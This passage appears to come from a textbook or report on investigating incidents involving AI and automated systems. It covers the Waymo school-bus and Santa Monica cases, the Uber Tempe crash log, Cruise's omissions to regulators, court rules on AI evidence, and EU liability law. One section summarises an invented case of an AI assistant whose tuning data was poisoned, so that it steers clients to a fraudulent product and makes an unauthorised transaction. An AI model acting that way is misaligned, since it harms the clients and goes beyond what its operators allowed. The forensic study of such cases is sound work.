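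- Did the screen show the lights and stop arms, and how sharp and how recent was the picture?
- How long did the worker have, and were other cars waiting for help?
- What had Waymo taught the worker about school buses in Texas?
- What did "No" mean? The prompt combined two questions, so the worker may have meant that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off.

Investigators could show the same pictures to other remote workers who don't know what happened next. If many of them also answered "No", replacing one worker would not prevent a repeat. Investigators also need to examine the software's design, since it let a single answer release the car.

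The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and its list of *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* still showed the case as ongoing on 20 April 2026. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the agency is also investigating an incident on 25 March in which a Waymo car passed a bus. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about companies' use of remote workers.

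### What to secure first

*AI forensics* is the investigation of an AI system after an incident, to a standard that can withstand challenge. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, divide it into four phases: collection, preservation, analysis and reporting. For each phase, they describe what an investigator can do with each level of access. They call the procedure "a first scaffold, not a validated standard" and have not evaluated it on a body of real investigations.

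Evidence collection begins with whatever will disappear soonest, a rule adapted from ordinary computer forensics. Parameters and training data will probably still exist next week, so they can wait even if they would explain more.

| Evidence, shortest-lived first | Why an investigator may not get it |
|---|---|
| Intermediate calculations in the chip's memory | The next request may overwrite them |
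| The full input, as the model received it | It usually disappears with the request unless software logs it |
| Messages in transit between systems | Nobody was recording them |
| The server's working memory | Few tools can interpret it |
| Logs | Nobody switched logging on |
| Databases that the model searches | Staff have since changed the contents |
| Records of a software agent's actions | The software never stored them |
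| The model's parameters | The provider holds them |
| Training data and its history | The original developer holds them |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the people who first notice the harm may be unable to get either the short-lived or the durable evidence. The short-lived evidence survives only if someone arranged to record it before the incident, and the durable evidence usually belongs to the provider.

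The list also leaves out human memory, which fades over time and changes once people learn the outcome. After the woman with stomach pain came to harm, the ambulance service should have stopped any automatic deletion of logs, saved a copy of the dispatcher's screen, and interviewed the dispatcher before discussing the patient's injuries with her. It could have requested the model's training data a few days later.

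### Keeping the version that failed

To preserve evidence, investigators must be able to show that nobody has altered it. For a fixed file, such as a set of parameters, they can record a digital fingerprint and the name of everyone who handles it. Other evidence keeps changing, so they have to copy it at a known moment, and the copy may already differ from what the system used.

The provider may also update or retire the model between the incident and the investigation. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for *model version attestation*, a verifiable, timestamped link between an output and the exact version, settings and retrieved material that produced it. The AI Act requires logs but does not define such a link. The model fingerprint in the ranker's log would supply part of this link if the service keeps the log and someone keeps the old model.

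Waymo's earlier trouble with school buses shows how much a car's behaviour can depend on its software version. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced a series of illegal passes to a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that release, the system could wrongly treat a car that had stopped for a bus as being in the way and drive it on to clear the road. Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

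The January event happened two months after that fix. An investigator who assumed that the old fault had returned might have studied the prediction software and overlooked the remote worker. But the worker's answer may not explain the other cases. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. To sort the incidents by cause, NHTSA will need the software version and the remote messages for each one.

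The count of safe miles also has to restart with each new version. Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), but those miles were driven before the August release and could not have revealed a fault it introduced.

### What each level of access can support

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate their analysis phase with an invented case. A financial firm uses another company's AI assistant, which starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and finally makes an unauthorised transaction. Three parties investigate, and each can support a different conclusion.

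| Investigator | Access | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | White-box: parameters and training data | Someone planted bad examples in the data used to adjust the model | High |
| Financial firm | Grey-box: logs, prompts, database and records of transactions | A suspect database entry does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and the policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
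| Regulator | Black-box: outputs and a reported version number | The harmful behaviour was systematic, but its source is unclear | Low |

The regulator can build and test an imitation of the model, but a fault in the imitation may not exist in the original. Even the provider's methods for tracing behaviour to training examples are often approximate, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the results as indications rather than proof. They also ask investigators to consider the possibility that the system caused harm while working as built, without being attacked.

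The framework's ranking works best when the fault is inside the model. In Austin, investigators would learn more from the message log, the bus video and an interview with the worker than from the model's parameters, although the framework would class a log as grey-box evidence. The party with the deepest access may also have the most to lose from an honest finding. Waymo and the school district are both formal parties to the NTSB investigation, and the district's video does not depend on Waymo.

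### Reading the log of the Uber crash

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise. Uber gave investigators the system's data and a playback of what the sensors had recorded. From these, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software classified her:

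| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the next lane and not moving |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
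| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

A saliency map could have explained one of these classifications, but the more important fault appears in the sequence. Whenever the software changed the label, it discarded her earlier positions. It therefore treated her as a newly detected object each time and could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not provided for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

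When the software finally recognised an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do to prevent violent reactions to false alarms. After that second, even the hardest braking the design allowed could not prevent the collision. The system was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

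Investigators also checked evidence against other sources. The operator said she had been using the system's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no input from her for 19 minutes, and her phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme. The dashboard video made the woman who was hit seem invisible until two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the road at the same hour could see considerably further than the video suggested. Uber's figures for speed and movement agreed with those from separate recorders that Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had built in.

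Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when the object's label changes, and brakes hard even when braking can only reduce the force of a collision. It put a second operator back in each car and began monitoring operators' attention as they drove. The city put rocks in place of a decorative brick path on the median that looked like a place to cross. The federal regulator, NHTSA, did less. The NTSB asked it to require a safety report from every company testing such cars and to evaluate those reports. The safety engineer Phil Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the NTSB rated NHTSA's responses to both requests unacceptable.

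### Replaying the event

A replay feeds the recorded inputs back into the system, and a counterfactual test then changes something to see whether the result would have been different. The order of the steps matters:

1. Restore the version, settings and inputs from the time of the event.
2. Run the system with nothing changed, and check that the output matches the record.
3. Change one thing and run it again.
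4. If the output varies by chance, repeat each run many times and compare the ranges.

The investigator can't interpret step three without a match at step two. Suppose the log gives the woman with stomach pain a score of 0.21, but the provider has since retrained the ranker and deleted the old version. The new version gives her 0.34 from the same notes, and 0.50 when someone fills in an answer to the question that the call-taker never asked. The missing answer affects the new version's score, but nobody can tell whether it affected the original 0.21.

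Driving accidents are also hard to replay because once the simulated car brakes earlier than the real one did, the recorded images no longer match what its cameras would capture. Software has to generate the rest of the scene, including how other people would have reacted.

Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash had to make assumptions of this kind. The car had a factory-built emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with this system on, using 20 variations in how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB notes that the model assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed.

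The companies had also said they did not run both systems at once because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. A what-if test is more useful when the alternative was practical. Uber later made Volvo's system available while its own was driving, so the obstacles could be overcome.

Companies also rerun accidents with improved software. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB how its new software would have handled the crash. Such a rerun can test a repair, but investigators still need the old version to establish the cause.

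### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, eleven days after the Austin event, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. In this case, investigators have to establish how quickly the system detected her and whether it should have slowed down before she appeared.

Early accounts were partly wrong or incomplete. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) reported that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) used video from the school and the Waymo car, and found that she had got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign, then crossed quickly between it and the SUV in front. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph where the limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school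 zone. These findings are also preliminary.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before hitting her. It adds that, according to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The Robot Report points out that this is hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video, and the NTSB has yet to publish an impact speed.

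Even if the figures are right, the comparison may cover only the braking. Waymo did not name the model it used, but it had already published one for this purpose. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues explain in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* that their imaginary human driver has the same speed and earlier behaviour as the tested car, and differs only in the response to the danger. If Waymo used that model, its attentive human was also driving at 17 mph past a queue of cars outside a school, so the comparison could not show whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly.

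A rough calculation shows why this matters. A car that brakes with deceleration $a$ over a distance $d$ slows from $v_0$ to:

$$v=\sqrt{v_0^2-2ad}$$

On Waymo's figures, $2ad$ was at least $17^2-6^2=253$. Stopping from 15 mph requires only $15^2=225$, so a car that started at that speed would have stopped before reaching her, assuming it was in the same place when she appeared and braked just as hard. The human driver in the model, who travels farther before braking, would still have hit her at about 11 mph after starting at 15 mph. Quick reactions and a lower starting speed both help, but Waymo's comparison accounts only for quick reactions.

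The calculation supports NHTSA's decision to ask whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, as well as how fast it braked. It doesn't show that the car broke a speed limit. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a newer model of a human driver that it says can represent someone who anticipates risks. Waymo offers the research code under an academic licence, so independent researchers could apply the model to this collision if they had the car's recordings.

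### Telling regulators everything

The analysis is of little use if the company controls what investigators see. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and steered the car towards the edge of the road, dragging her about 20 feet.

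Cruise staff met regulators the next day and did not mention the dragging. They tried to play the full video, but poor internet connections probably kept regulators from seeing it clearly, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct. California's motor vehicle department said Cruise had not shown it the dragging, and suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

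Cruise recalled 950 cars to change what they do after a collision. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and in a separate criminal case it admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the driverless taxi business that December.

Investigators should obtain their own copy of the recording, up to the vehicle's final stop, and a written account of everything the vehicle did. A company may also dispute what data it has, as Tesla did in a Florida lawsuit.

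The investigators' report can also mislead if it presents every finding with equal confidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want investigators to grade each claim by the access they had to support it. In the ambulance case, investigators could treat the dispatcher's acceptance of the ranking at 19:43:25 as established, because the service's log recorded it. They might call the effect of the unasked question probable if they had tested it only on a similar version of the system, and leave open whether retraining had introduced the fault.

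### Causes without blame

The NTSB's regulations describe its investigations as fact-finding proceedings with "no adverse parties", and the agency does not assign fault. Federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages arising from the accident. This gives people less reason to hide a mistake, though they may still face other proceedings.

An accident usually has several causes, in the sense that changing any one of them would have prevented it or made it less severe. In Tempe, the NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's crossing, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. An investigator includes a cause because changing it could prevent another death, not to rank guilt. Blame also depends on what each person had a duty to do. In a separate criminal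 case, the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Similarly, the remote worker's "No" in Austin helps to explain why the car moved but doesn't establish that the worker was careless. The investigation is still necessary even though five other vehicles passed the bus, because a better prompt or a second check could change how thousands of cars behave, while correcting one of those drivers changes only that person's behaviour.

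Finding causes carefully takes time. Koopman expects the NTSB's final report on the school buses 12 to 24 months after the investigation began, and its recommendations will not be binding. NHTSA can act sooner through recalls. Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, noted in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* that the school district had documented 19 illegal passes and then asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. She asked the company whether it would comply. According to Koopman, Waymo refused. A pause limited to those hours would have protected children before anyone agreed on the cause.

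## Judging a case in court

Federal law keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages, so anyone who sues over an accident has to prove the case with other evidence. When the case involves an AI system, a court may face four questions, and an explanation that answers one may not help with another.

| Question | What the judge has to inspect | What experts can supply |
|---|---|---|
| May a party use the system's output as evidence? | Whether tests of the system resemble the case, and whether the opponent had a fair chance to examine it | Error rates, an account of the training, a rerun |
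| What must each side disclose? | Whether the material matters to the case, and whether the request is proportionate | Where the data is, how to recover it, whether a copy is complete |
| Who is liable? | What care or safety the law required | What the system did, and whether a practical change would have prevented the harm |
| Did a public body use the system lawfully? | Its legal powers, and the checks it made beforehand | Whether those checks could have revealed a fault |

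Suppose the woman with stomach pain sues, and the ambulance service offers the ranker's score for her, 0.21, as evidence. If the service only wants to show what the dispatcher saw, the court needs an accurate log, and it doesn't matter whether the score was right. If the service wants to show that she was at low risk, it is using the score as a medical opinion, and the court has to ask how often the ranker's scores are wrong.

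### When software gives an expert's opinion

American federal judges test expert opinions before a jury hears them. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the party that calls an expert must show that four things are more likely than not: the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the opinion rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable methods, and the expert applied those methods reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges ask whether the method can be tested, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong results, what standards govern its use, and whether the field accepts it. The judge decides only whether the opinion is reliable enough for jurors to consider, not whether it is right.

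Rule 702 was written for human witnesses. Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a face-recognition program and does not know how it works. If an expert relies on the program, Rule 702 applies. If the person who pressed the button only reports the match, the rule may not apply, and the defence cannot cross-examine the program.

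To close this gap, the committee published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. It would apply the four requirements of Rule 702 to software output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. A revised draft from May 2026 would ordinarily require the party offering the output to provide an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

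A note attached to the draft lists what a judge would usually check. For the ranker's score, the judge would ask about:

- *Training data.* Did it include enough people like this patient?
- *Validation.* Did anyone test the ranker on calls like hers, or only on easier ones?
- *Records.* What does the system store and delete, and can an expert reproduce the 0.21?
- *Independent evaluation.* Has anyone other than the provider tested it, and can her own expert get access?
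- *Information.* Has she learned as much about how the score arose as she would learn about a doctor's opinion?

The note also recommends that judges usually exclude results that nobody can explain, but the party offering them could still get them admitted if an expert described how the system was trained and validation studies showed a low error rate. Accepting test results in place of an explanation seems right. Given what Bilodeau and colleagues found, a judge could not learn much about reliability from a chart of Shapley credits.

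Of the 59 comments on the published proposal that arrived by the deadline, three supported it without reservation, 27 wanted changes and 27 opposed it. Lexvisio's *federal rules committee still reviewing ai expert witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the proposal redundant because the existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis. The Justice Department argued that judges can already demand an expert, and that the problem of AI evidence without one has not yet appeared in court.

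Other critics feared that a rule for evidence offered without experts would encourage parties to leave experts out. The Washington Legal Foundation's notice *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) predicts that the rule would let in more unreliable testimony. Many commenters found the original term, "machine-generated" evidence, too broad. The revised draft refers to artificial intelligence instead, to make clear that it does not cover emails or faxes, but its definition of AI differs from the Justice Department's.

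The Justice Department's claim that the problem has yet to appear is doubtful. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that defenders are already seeing such evidence. She said a plain copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns or relationships does an expert's work. The law professor Andrea Roth added that a judge today could admit the tool's conclusion through an ordinary witness, without scrutiny under Rule 702. If she is right, the existing rules leave a gap, and the proposed rule would not be redundant. The revised draft also partly addresses the fear about missing experts, since it normally requires an expert.

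On 7 May 2026, the committee nevertheless held the draft back for further study, and Furman reported this to its parent committee for the June meeting. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule was at least three years from taking effect. The committee met again in Boston on 15 October and opened with a panel on *deepfakes*, realistic recordings or images fabricated with AI (Brinsa, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, 2026). No new rule on AI evidence is in force, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

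The committee's separate draft on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), concerns whether an item is genuine. At present, a party can usually get a video admitted by calling a witness who recognises the people in it. Under the draft, if an opponent produced enough evidence of fabrication, that party would have to persuade the judge that the video is more likely than not authentic. Only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had faced a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026), but the survey could not count fakes that nobody challenged. Brinsa describes a person who faced federal charges in Texas because an informant had supplied fabricated recordings, although nobody has established that AI produced them.

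The committee's adviser has proposed a list of warning signs, including missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps and gaps in the record of who held a file. An ambulance service that keeps careful logs will therefore find it easier to prove that its recordings are real.

### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. A 1984 statute had required the party relying on a computer record to prove that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered this requirement impractical, and Parliament repealed it in 1999. Courts then applied an older presumption about mechanical instruments to computers.

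Courts can go badly wrong when they rely on a computer system, as they did with Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, which was not AI. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post office branches, after Horizon showed money missing from their accounts. The Post Office brought most of these prosecutions itself and insisted that the system was reliable. Branch managers who blamed the software could rarely prove it, because the Post Office and the supplier, Fujitsu, held the records of its faults.

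In 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall shown by Horizon as a real loss that the accused had to disprove. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by statute in 2024.

A system can be right nearly all the time and still be poor evidence of guilt. Suppose that among 10,000 branch accounts, the software creates a false shortfall in ten, and thieves create a real one in another ten. The software is correct for 9,990 accounts, or 99.9%. But prosecutors look only at the 20 accounts with shortfalls, and half of those are false. Draft Rule 707 would accept a low error rate, which has the same weakness, so a judge should ask how often the system errs in cases like the one before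 the court.

From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice consulted on how courts should treat evidence generated by software. It suggested exempting routine digital material, such as text messages and photographs, from any new rule. Marshall, Christie and colleagues had already proposed a two-stage approach in *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (2021). A party relying on computer evidence would first disclose the computer's known faults, error logs and records of changes, and would have to prove more only if these gave reason for doubt.

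The main argument against abolishing the presumption outright is that proving every device worked would delay trials, usually for no benefit. Almost every criminal case now involves a phone, a till or a camera. A duty to disclose known faults would be much less of a burden and could have helped many of the people convicted on Horizon's figures.

For a trained model, even that duty would not be enough. When the ranker gives a very sick patient a low score, it produces no error message, and the software may be running as its developers intended. A court that asks only whether the computer was "working properly" could therefore miss the error. The court should also ask how accurate the model has been on similar patients.

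### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph before hitting a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

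Soon after the crash, the car sent a record of it to Tesla's servers. When the plaintiffs asked for this record, Tesla said it could not find the record. The plaintiffs then recovered the data from the car's Autopilot computer, and Tesla eventually located a copy on its servers. Tesla called its failure to produce the record a mistake, while the plaintiffs accused it of hiding the record. The data helped the plaintiffs reconstruct what the software had detected before the impact.

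At trial, Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted he was reaching for his phone. The plaintiffs answered that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla.

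The jury valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's 33% share was about $43 million. The jurors added $200 million in *punitive damages*, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. Tesla alone had to pay these, which brought its total to about $243 million.

Reaching the 67–33 split took a moral judgement, because it meant comparing the fault of a distracted driver with that of a company that could have foreseen the distraction. American law leaves that judgement to the jury. An expert can work out where the car would have stopped if it had braked earlier, but could not have calculated the split. The jurors needed to know what the car had detected, what information it had given the driver and where Tesla allowed the system to operate, but they did not need to understand Autopilot's neural networks.

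After the trial, Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued, among other things, that the evidence about the missing data was irrelevant because nothing Tesla did with the data after the crash could have caused the crash. It also argued that the evidence was prejudicial because jurors who believed the company had hidden data might punish it for that instead of for the car's design.

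This argument has some force. Federal courts have a separate rule for lost electronic evidence, Civil Rule 37(e), which reserves the harshest penalties for parties that meant to deprive their opponents of it. But the rule applies only when nobody can restore or replace the data, and the plaintiffs had recovered it. The history of the data was also relevant to how far jurors should trust Tesla's account of its own records. A judge can limit the prejudice by telling jurors what they may use such evidence for. Judge Beth Bloom denied Tesla's motions in February 2026.

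The case then went to a federal appeals court. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court in July 2026 to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argued that excessive awards discourage useful innovation and that the trial court had failed to apply a limit in Florida law. Three times Tesla's share of the compensation is about $129 million, so this limit would save the company about $71 million.

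A lower award would still give companies a strong financial reason to build safer systems. It might do less to make them preserve and hand over data, because a company may avoid an award entirely by keeping unfavorable records out of court.

### Europe's new rules on proof

Few injured people can pay someone to extract data from a damaged computer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive puts manufacturers at a disadvantage if they withhold evidence. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers pay for injuries that defective products cause, even if no one was careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

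Under Article 9, an injured person must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who sees them. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form, which could mean a readable account of a log instead of millions of raw entries. The manufacturer can also ask for evidence from the injured person.

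She normally has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Article 10 lets the court presume some of this:

| What the court finds | What it presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect |
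| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of such a defect | A causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, especially for technical reasons, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. Suppose the ranker's provider refuses to release the version that gave the woman her score of 0.21. The court presumes that the ranker was defective, but she still has to show that it caused her injury, because every ambulance may have been busy for fifty minutes however she was ranked. The service's record of its vehicles that evening could settle this without anyone having to explain the model.

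The presumption for excessive difficulty was designed with AI in mind. According to the directive's preamble, a claimant does not have to explain an AI system's characteristics or how they make her case harder to prove. Manufacturers can fairly complain that "excessive difficulties" is vague and that almost any trained model is complicated. But the claimant must still show that a defect or a causal link is likely, so complexity alone will not win her case. Courts in different countries may disagree about how much evidence that takes.

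A missing log can also count against a manufacturer. The preamble gives the example of a product that lacks the means of logging required by law, which the court would presume defective. The AI Act's logging duties will not cover the ranker until December 2027. For about a year, a provider could sell a new ranker that keeps no logs without triggering this presumption, unless another law requires logs.

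The Product Liability Directive does not make an ambulance service liable merely for using a defective product, so a claim that the dispatcher or her managers were careless depends on national law. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. The Product Liability Directive also does not compensate people for lost liberty, so someone police detain after a false face match would need another legal route.

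Each member state must write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. If a state is late, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, though national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. Products on the market before that date remain under the 1985 rules, which lack these duties and presumptions.

### Secret scores and untested cameras

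People can also challenge a public body's decision to use a system at all. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges in Wisconsin after a drive-by shooting. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison mentioned his high scores from COMPAS, the tool that ProPublica found raised false alarms disproportionately about Black defendants. The developer kept the formula secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could see how COMPAS had weighed the facts about him. Loomis argued that this denied him a fair procedure.

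In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. It reasoned that he could check the public records and questionnaire answers behind the scores, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it forbade judges to use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required written warnings with the scores:

- The developer does not disclose how the tool weighs its factors.
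- The scores rest on data about groups and cannot identify a particular person who will reoffend.
- Nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies had questioned whether it rated minority offenders as too risky.

One reasonable defence of the decision is that judges who sentence without a tool also have biases, and nobody can inspect how they weigh the facts either. But a judge who reads these warnings still does not know whether a particular score is too high, or by how much. Even if every fact about Loomis was correct, the weights COMPAS gave those facts could have been unjustified. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem.

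The Wisconsin courts could have examined the formula in private or let a defence expert see it under a confidentiality order. The EU's Court of Justice has since required companies that claim trade secrets in credit scoring to show the disputed material to a court or regulator.

English judges treated a similar secret very differently in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the force's use of live face recognition in public places in Cardiff, where it compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The Court of Appeal found that officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, and that the force's assessment of the effects on privacy was deficient. It also found that the force had not done all it reasonably could to find out whether the software was biased by race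 or sex.

The police replied that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The court held that the police still had to investigate the software, because the law requires a public body to consider equality for itself. The force could not test for bias with its own records because it deleted the faces of people who did not match. The software's maker had refused to reveal details of its training data. The judges accepted that commercial secrecy might be understandable, but held that it did not excuse the police. Although they did not find that the software was biased, the force lost on this point because it had not tried to find out whether it was.

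Loomis relied on a general right to a fair procedure, while Bridges relied on a statute that requires public bodies to consider equality in advance. The English approach is more useful for oversight because it puts pressure on the police force, which, unlike a defendant, can refuse to buy software it is not allowed to test.

After the ruling, South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police had the National Physical Laboratory test the face-recognition software they used. The laboratory reported in 2023 that it found no statistically significant difference between groups at strict settings, but false matches were more common among Black people at looser ones. The police could act on this finding because they choose the setting.

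An English ambulance service that had never compared its ranker's errors across ethnic groups could face the same kind of challenge, even if no patient could prove the ranking had harmed them. The judge would mostly need to read the service's own documents, such as its risk assessment and test results. An expert could advise on whether the tests covered enough patients to reveal a difference between groups.

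### Should judges develop the rules case by case?

In *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the law professor Ashley Deeks argues that judges should take the lead by demanding explanations in the cases that reach them and letting the rulings accumulate. A court reviewing a criminal sentence might need to know which factors raised the defendant's score, while a court reviewing a government agency's policy might need an account of the whole model. Developers would learn from the rulings what kind of explanation each setting requires. Legislators would not have to predict how the technology will develop, and judges have long experience applying broad standards to particular facts.

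Deeks distinguishes explanations based on a model's inner workings from those based only on how its outputs respond to its inputs. The second kind would probably have helped Loomis. Without seeing the formula, an expert could have changed one answer at a time and seen how his score changed, although Loomis's lawyer would still have had to make the results clear to the judge.

*Bridges* supports her argument, because the judges had to decide only what one police force should have checked, and their answer was clear enough for other forces to follow. The slow progress of Rule 707 supports it too. According to Furman's minutes, some members of the evidence committee wanted to see real cases before writing a rule on deepfakes. In the meantime, individual judges have to manage without one.

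But courts are slow. More than six years passed between the crash in Florida and the jury's verdict, and by then Tesla had changed its software many times. Courts also decide only disputes that someone discovers, can afford to bring and does not settle. In 2024, just before trial, Tesla settled a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer whose car had crashed on Autopilot. Settlement spares a family years of litigation, but it gives other courts no ruling to follow.

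A judge who hears poor evidence can also create a poor precedent. The judges in *Loomis* approved a tool they did not fully understand, and later defendants in Wisconsin have had to argue against that decision. A provider that sells to ambulance services in several countries may face a different standard of explanation in each, which raises its costs without necessarily making patients safer.

Case law works better when other rules guarantee that the evidence exists. A judge cannot order a service to produce a log it never kept, or a provider to rerun a model it has deleted. Legislators and regulators can require services to keep logs and providers to keep models before anyone is hurt. It is harder to settle in advance how much of this material a patient, a defendant or a jury needs to see, and judges are well placed to decide that when a dispute reaches court.

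## Answering the person affected

Few people harmed by a bad decision ever go to court. The woman who waited fifty minutes may only want an answer from the ambulance service, and without one she can't judge whether she has a case. She needs to learn four things:

- *That software was involved.* Nobody told Seattle's callers this.
- *Which facts about her it used.* She is the person most likely to notice that one of them is wrong.
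- *What people did.* A dispatcher may have thought about the ranking or merely clicked to accept it.
- *How to contest the result.* She needs the name of a reviewer and an account of her legal rights, which Mansi and colleagues call "legally informative" information.

Her lawyer's first letter should ask the service to preserve the log and the model, because the service may be free to delete the log after six months.

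### What the EU's Court of Justice decided

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that computers make without human involvement if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Under Article 15, that person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this was a right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it is.

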